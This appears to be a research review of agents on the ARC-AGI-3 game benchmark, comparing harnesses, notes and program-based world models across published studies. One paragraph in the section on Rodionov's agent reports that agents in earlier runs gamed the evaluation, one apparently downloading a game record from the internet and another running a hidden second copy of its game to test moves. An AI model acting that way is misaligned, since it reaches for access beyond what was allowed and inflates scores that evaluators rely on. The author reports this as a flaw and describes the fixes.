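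OpenAI had already seen a smaller version of this effect on the public games in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with one that kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six.

Progress in the offline contest needs to be considered separately because its entries must run on limited hardware. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games, essentially by trial and error, using a network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes The Duck, the leading entry at the end of June 2026, by a company called Tufa Labs. It used an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse when given hand-made tools.

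Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%, though nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents test their ideas with short runs of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected rules and any scripts worth reusing in files. The system does not train the model's weights on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in those files or in the model's current context.

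### How the early models failed

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why both models had scored below 0.5%. Its staff wrote a strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the traces with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule that would help them win. In the game cn04, for example, Opus had found by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which was the right idea. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following false signs of progress in the top row. The models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris.

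Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never corrected its mistake. In ar25, Opus understood by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it completed the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then started inventing rules about punching holes.

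ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory, whereas Opus tended to settle on a wrong one. In ar25, GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of committing to that idea.

I would not read all of this as poor understanding, because the harness also made the models forget.

When OpenAI examined Sol's failures, it found that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about its last 42 grids. The grids from the first level of ar25 would have been dropped well before step 227.

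### What the later agents wrote down

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. For the building with the coloured doors, such notes might look like this (the example is invented):

```
rule:  press P[c] -> D[c] open
now:   D[red] shut, D[blue] open
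goal:  reach exit behind D[red]
plan:  P[red], D[red], exit
```

The first line will still apply on the next level, but a record of successful moves would not. The notes alone don't prove that Astra relied on them. One way to test this would be to change a rule in the notes and see whether Astra's next move changes.

Other systems have the model write each game as a program. One is Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It divides the work into two problems. State grounding means deciding which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties and relations to track. Mechanism discovery means finding out how an action changes that state and writing the rule as code. Schema then tests and repairs the program and uses it to plan, much as WorldCoder does.

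The paint game cd82, in which Opus 4.7 never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it, is a good case for this division. Suppose that in a simplified version the container can face four ways, and there is a canvas with four sides and a small picture in the top-left corner. One key turns the container and another applies paint. An agent using Schema's approach could proceed as follows:

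1. Ground the state. The agent replaces the 4,096 cells with the direction of the container and a note of which sides of the canvas have paint on them. That leaves 4 × 2⁴ = 64 possible states.
2. Propose a mechanism. The first time the agent applies paint, the top side changes colour, so it writes "painting colours the top side".
3. Test it. The agent turns the container once and paints again. The program predicts that nothing new will happen, but the right side changes colour.
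4. Repair the program. "Painting colours the side that the container faces" fits both results.
5. Guess the goal. The small picture shows a canvas with three painted sides: top, right and bottom. The agent guesses that it has to copy the picture.
6. Plan. Only the bottom side is missing, so the program gives the plan "turn, paint". If the level ends, the guess about the goal was probably right. If the canvas matches the picture and the level doesn't end, the agent needs another guess.

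Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, the system used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This rule can raise the average even if the stronger model or setting doesn't help. For example, a system that scored 60 or 100 on a game with equal probability would average 80 for one run but 90 under this rule.

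*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its agents write one function that reduces the grid to the few fields that matter and another that predicts how an action changes them. With Sol, the agents scored 85.1% on the public games. They saved code for 22 of the 25 games, about 4,400 lines in all, or about 200 per game. OPINE-World, by Courtis and colleagues, also takes this general approach.

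These are all public-set scores, which ARC Prize won't list on its official leaderboard because designers can fit a harness to games they have seen. ARC Prize had evidence of this from a harness that researchers at Duke University built using three of the public games. When it tried the harness on the others, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without the harness. Astra's results on the semi-private games are much better evidence that an agent can learn rules its designers never saw.

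### Testing the model instead of the score

An agent can complete a level with a wrong theory, so it makes sense to test the theory separately. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase protocol for this called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment without any goal or reward. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop exploring. It then gets a task in a new environment derived from the one it explored. It knows in advance what type of task to expect, but not the details.

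Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each. In the first task, the agent watches a recording with parts covered up and picks the hidden part of the last frame from six options. In the lamp room, the recording might show somebody pressing the plate while a cover hides the door. In the second, a rule changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. For example, the plate might stop opening the door. The agent gets partial credit for noticing late and none for a false alarm. In the third, the agent has to make part of the grid match a target arrangement without using the reset. If the target were an open door and a dark lamp, the agent would have to press the plate and remove the bulb. An agent that thought the lamp opened the door would consider that target impossible.

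Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The human score was higher in every environment and on every type of task. That score is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem, which the researchers chose because many online participants made little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, the human score would be perfect even if only five of the 20 people solved it. Each model had one attempt. The models were therefore compared with a good human performance on each problem, and a typical participant would have done worse.

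The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. People reset every environment at least once, while Claude never used the reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people also tended to repeat more of their previous actions than the models did. The overlap was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, where 1 means identical sequences of actions. Repeating a sequence with one change is a simple controlled experiment, although the study didn't test whether resetting caused people to learn more. People also waited more, which shows how the environment changes when the player does nothing.

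The models were also slow to revise a rule. In the task with covered frames, they sometimes detected that the recording contradicted a rule they had learned, but still answered according to it. Scores rose steadily with the cost of the model in only 25 of the 43 environments, so spending more on computing didn't reliably help. The models did better in the 17 environments that involve chance than in the deterministic ones, so chance was evidently not their main problem.

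All five models are older than the ones that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, so we can infer little about Astra or Fable from these results. Repeating the method with those two would be worthwhile because it could show whether an agent that scores 100% has also learned things about the game that it didn't need to win.

### What small games leave untested

The ARC-AGI-3 games test several kinds of novelty at once, since players meet new objects, new combinations and longer problems from level to level. But the games are small, and most of what happens is visible. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, a 2026 study that recorded people thinking aloud as they played, found that both people and language models guess some mechanisms before triggering them, by analogy with things they know. Such guesses would help less in a game where a key locked every door it touched. The study also recommends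 games with effects that are harder to see in nearby cells, plans with more interdependent steps, and worlds too large to model exactly.

The last of these would be hard on agents that write programs. When a 200-line program can reproduce a game cell by cell, a single wrong prediction proves that the program needs fixing. In a kitchen, no program will predict every pixel, so the agent has to decide which errors matter. The ARC-AGI-3 games also have no randomness, which several of the systems that write rules or programs can't handle. AutumnBench does include randomness, but only in small grids.

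Mistakes in these games are also easy to reverse. A player can restart a level and often undo a move, and nothing in the game changes until the player's next move. A robot, by contrast, may get only one attempt to test whether a shelf will hold its weight.

Finally, an agent can intervene in a game almost only through the player's own actions. If a game let the player press the plate but not touch the lamp, an agent that wrongly believed the lamp opened the door could still complete every level at full speed.

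## Does an explicit world model help an agent that is already capable?

Some of the agents that scored near 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games wrote each game as a program, while others only kept notes. We can't tell from their scores whether the programs helped, because the agents also differed in their language models, memory and instructions. Explicit causal structure did better in Madapathi's 408 training runs, but those networks started with no prior training, whereas a language model has already learned a lot about doors, keys and games. Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, built one of the agents that write programs and then tested which of its parts mattered.

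### An agent with everything at once

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, maintain a Python program that predicted each new grid and use it to plan its moves. Codex had to test the program by replay verification after every change and keep simplifying it by replacing special cases with shared rules, a rough substitute for minimising description length. A separate tool carried out Codex's plans one move at a time and stopped at the first wrong prediction.

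With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and scored 41.29%. The combination worked, but the study could not show which part was responsible.

Rodionov also found that agents in earlier versions of the test had been getting information they shouldn't have. One appears to have downloaded a record of the game from the internet, and another to have started a second copy of its game to try out moves without having them count. Agents with fewer instructions were more likely to do this, so a comparison that ignored it would have made the simpler designs look better than they were. Before the runs reported here, Rodionov hid the names of the games, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies.

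### Taking the agent apart

For *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), Rodionov built four variants of a simpler agent, each adding something to the one before:

- **Notes.** The agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Program.** It must also maintain a program that models the game and plans moves, organised however it likes.
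- **Simplification.** Whenever the agent stops, typically after finishing or failing a level, a control program tells it to simplify and generalise its model before it continues.
- **Verification.** The program must have a fixed layout, with separate parts for the rules, the starting state, drawing the grid and planning. Rodionov supplies templates and testing tools, and instructs the agent to check after every change that the program reproduces all the recorded grids cell for cell.

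Each variant played every public game once for each combination of two models and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 playthroughs. "Extra high" is the setting above "high". The last column compares token use, with each kind of token weighted by its price.

| Model and effort | Notes | Program | Simplification | Verification | Cost of verification relative to notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
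| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 times |

The model and its effort usually mattered more than the variant. The average score across the four variants rises from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row. Within any one row, the best and worst variants are at most 14.5 points apart. Every variant did better with more effort and with GPT-5.5.

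With GPT-5.5, more reasoning effort also improved the score for notes more than verification did, and used far fewer extra tokens. Going from high to extra high effort raised the score by almost 14 points and used 8% more tokens, while adding verification at high effort raised it by 7 points and more than tripled the tokens.

Requiring a program but no checks lowered the score in three of the four settings, including both with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that building a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Adding simplification improved on the program alone in every setting except the weakest, where it may have led the agent to reorganise a model it had not yet got right.

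These differences call for some caution because each setting had only one run per game. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran one unchanged agent ten times on twenty of the public games, and its average score had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If Rodionov's agents varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The bare program's 2.8-point loss with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort would then mean very little, and even its 7.7-point loss at high effort could be chance.

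A single game can also move the average noticeably. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification agent got stuck on a wrong idea in one game and scored 4.76, while the notes agent scored over 90 on the same game. A perfect score on that game would have raised the verification agent's average from 74.8 to 78.6.

The result for verification is stronger because the verification variant came first in all four settings, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the variants were equally good. But replaying the record may not be what helped, because the same variant also introduced the fixed layout, the templates and the testing tools. Rodionov also didn't test verification without simplification.

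### A more accurate program, a lower score

Checking probably matters more than the program itself, because an unchecked program can be as wrong as an unchecked note and takes more work to write. With replay, the agent can at least see when its program contradicts something that has already happened.

But an agent can also spend too much effort on its world model. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared several ways of deciding when an agent should build a program. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent scored 88.49 when it could ask a separate builder to write or repair a program. When every failed check automatically triggered a repair, the programs reproduced the recorded moves much more accurately, but the score was lower, at 83.07.

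With one run of each, that difference could also be chance. It still shows that a more accurate program doesn't necessarily lead to a higher score. Lehmann and colleagues give two reasons. An agent can misunderstand the goal even if its program predicts every grid correctly, and the program helps only if consulting it leads the agent to choose a better next move. In the lamp room, an agent that already knows it should step on the plate gains nothing by working out exactly how the lamp flickers.

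### When notes are enough

Rodionov then tried notes and verification with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Both agents had some improvements that the earlier variants lacked, such as a prompt to look for missed clues after a long struggle, so we can compare them with each other but not directly with those variants.

| Effort | Variant | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
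| Extra high | Notes | 92.34 | 178 | – |
| Extra high | Verification | 98.97 | 183 | 8,347 |
| Maximum | Notes | 95.97 | 183 | 10,111 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.77 | 183 | 7,758 |

At maximum effort, the notes agent completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. So Sol did not need a permanent program, scheduled simplification or replay verification to finish these games. Verification still reduced the number of actions by 23% at that effort, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens.

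All these games are public and came out before OpenAI released Sol, so Sol's training data may include some of them. Rodionov didn't tell the agents which benchmark they were playing, but a model might still recognise a game from its pictures.

The name "notes" is also slightly misleading, because all of Rodionov's agents could run Python. The notes agent could write a quick script to simulate a few moves and then throw it away. Its results show that it didn't need to maintain a program, but it may still have needed code.

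*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an agent without code. Its agent receives pictures of the game, keeps notes and can look back at any earlier picture, but has no tool for writing or running programs. It scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, and between 98.9% and 99.2% in three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

This agent did have an explicit world model, though, written in prose. Han and colleagues instruct it to build "a compact, revisable model of the game", to state before each move what it expects to see, and to describe afterwards what changed, so that it can check its predictions. Prose can't be run like a program, so the language model has to work out the consequences of each rule in its reasoning, but that was evidently good enough for games of this size.

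### Is it the harness or the model?

It is easy to confuse the effect of a world model with the effect of remembering the game. OpenAI roughly tripled Sol's public score by letting it keep its reasoning and a summary of its history, without adding a simulator or new instructions about modelling. The change also cut output tokens to a sixth, because Sol no longer had to work out the game again before every move. Much of Sol's apparent inability to form a model therefore came from losing what it had already worked out.

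Han and colleagues measured several such changes with Sol, adding them one after another:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness, with each grid as text | 13.3 |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.3 |
| More actions and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation, with summaries | 65.8 |
| Notes, and instructions to build a compact model | 70.1 |
| Access to every earlier picture | 94.1 |
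| Exact colour values | 99.0 |

The instructions to build a model, together with the notes, added about 4 points, while being able to go back to the evidence added 24. An agent that can look at an old picture again can check a new theory against it, even if nobody knew which detail would matter when the picture was first seen.

How much each part adds depends on the rest of the system. Switching from text to pictures added 34 points near the start, though the 13.3 comes from ARC Prize's own run through a different interface. When the researchers put text back into the finished system, it did about as well as with pictures. They think the likely reason is that seven text grids take up about 28,000 tokens and seven pictures about 2,200, so pictures help a lot when the agent has little room for its history and much less once it can look things up. An explicit world model might likewise be very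 useful to an agent that loses track of its history, but nearly redundant if the agent retains it.

NVIDIA (2026) reports an even larger gain. Its coding agent, AVO, scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, up from a baseline that NVIDIA's subtitle gives as 30% for the model. AVO keeps a lasting memory, and a supervisor redirects it when it gets stuck. NVIDIA deliberately left out any layer for building world models, though a coding agent may write some code anyway.

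The two scores come from different tests. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 30% for a plain harness at high effort on the harder semi-private games. Han and colleagues calculate from ARC Prize's results for individual games that the same model scored 40.7% on the public ones, which is a fairer starting point. The reasoning settings also differed, and NVIDIA itself warns against treating the difference between the scores as a measurement of what AVO contributed.

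Opus 5 has reached 100% on the public games with three quite different systems. Tycho, which lets the agent decide whether to build a program, used 6,641 actions, AVO used 6,624, and Han and colleagues' agent used 7,302. All three keep a lasting record of the game or of what the agent has learned about it, and this seems to matter more than whether the agent writes a program.

The harness's design matters, however. Lehmann and Vahdati had models build their own harnesses without human help and revise them twice after seeing results from five games. On twenty other games, Opus 5's final harnesses averaged only 40%. They relied mainly on code written before the game began and called the model just 14 to 18 times per game, while Tycho makes hundreds of calls. Code written before any experience of a game can't contain that game's rules, so this result isn't evidence against programs that an agent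 writes as it learns. When Sol's revisions replaced linked conversations with separate calls and a limited memory, its score fell from 44% to 22%, roughly the reverse of OpenAI's result.

Lehmann and Vahdati also swapped some of the harnesses between models. Two weaker models, Terra and Luna, did no better with harnesses that Sol had built, so their own play was holding them back. But when Sol played through harnesses built by Claude Sonnet, it scored close to zero. Success therefore required both a good harness and a model that could play well through it. GPT-6 Astra had both, scoring between 92.6% and 97.6% with harnesses it built for itself.

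The offline contest also doesn't clearly show whether an explicit world model helps. The agents that Frieder describes record the rules they have confirmed, but their score also depends on many other choices, including speeding up the language model's output and training it further by reinforcement learning.

Tufa Labs, whose model played worse with hand-made tools, credited its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the third-placed entry in June had optional components for generating and comparing possible moves, but its best run used none of them. These entries ran on small models, which we might have expected to need the most support. A hand-made tool also builds in its designer's guess about what the games are like, and the agent may have to work around that guess.

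### Have strong agents outgrown explicit models?

One possible explanation for these results is that explicit models help weaker agents, which lose track of the rules or make mistakes when they simulate moves by reasoning alone, but a strong enough agent can do without them. Another is that strong agents still rely on explicit models and now build them without being told to. In that case, requiring a program adds little because the agent would have written one anyway, or something that serves the same purpose.

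If agents needed explicit world models less as they got stronger, verification should add less to their scores. Here is how much verification added to the notes agent's score in Rodionov's runs, in points and as a share of the points that agent was missing.

| Model and effort | Points gained | Share of missing points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 5.0 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 13.1 | 22% |
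| GPT-5.5, high | 6.8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 2.3 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 6.6 | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 2.8 | 69% |

The gain in points does not decline steadily down the table, and it could hardly be large at the bottom, where the notes agent already scored very close to 100. As a share of the points the notes agent missed, the gain from verification was largest for Sol. These figures are rough because they come from single runs and the agents changed between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but they don't show that strong agents stop needing a checked program.

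Scores are now so high that action counts are more informative. In an update to their study, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer OpenAI models (GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2), running each combination of policy and model three times. Every combination averaged at least 98.68% on the public games, even when the agent reasoned directly without a program. But an executable world model still reduced the number of actions that both GPT-6.2 models took.

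They have also become much cheaper to try. Opus 5 cost $2,986, and less than four months later GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100% on all 25 games for about $31. At that price, using three times as many tokens for verification may not matter much.

There is some direct evidence that strong agents build models without being told to. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that stores the whole history of a game in a searchable log and lets the agent run code, but doesn't require it to model anything. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its own programs for reading the board, simulating the game and planning. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to what Rodionov required of the verification agents.

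PRO-LONG may also be a cheap way to get the benefits. Strands Agents, whose own software uses the design, says the design needed 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. The agent can write a program when a game requires one and otherwise look up information.

Lehmann and colleagues found that the Claude models, unlike Astra, did not build a program unprompted. They still played nearly perfectly, and they used fewer actions when the system automatically repaired a program for them. So being a strong model is not enough to make it build a program unprompted, and whether it does may depend on how each company trains its models.

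Both readings are partly right if we distinguish world models written as programs from world models in general. Strong agents no longer need a program to complete the public games. But in every successful system described here, the agent can keep some account of the rules in code, notes or retained reasoning, and no experiment removes all three.

### What would settle it

Rodionov published the complete runs, so the easiest first step is to count how often the notes agents wrote scripts that simulated the game. If strong agents build models without being asked, these scripts should be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.4, and more common in the games where notes did as well as verification. If strong agents no longer need such models, the scripts should become rarer while scores keep rising.

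A new experiment could then test the same model with and without code, and separately with and without notes, while keeping its instructions and access to past observations the same. If explicit models only compensate for weak ability, removing code should hurt weak agents' performance and hardly affect that of strong ones. If strong agents depend on programs they write themselves, their performance should drop too. Comparing Rodionov's agents with Han and colleagues' can't answer this, because the two groups of agents also differ in what they see and how they remember it.

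The experiment would need new games that are hard enough that the best agents don't already score 100%. It would also need many more runs, about 28 of each variant for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, given the run-to-run variation that Lehmann and Vahdati measured.

An agent that did well without code or notes might still have an explicit model in its private reasoning, or it might be relying on habits that happen to suit the games. To tell these apart, the experimenters could change one rule partway through, let the agent see the change in one place, and ask what will happen in others. Suppose that pressing a plate used to open the door of the same colour but now shuts it, and the agent sees this happen with a red door. An agent with a general rule about plates and doors should expect the blue door to shut too, while one that has only learned what to do at each door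 would have to learn the change separately for the blue door.
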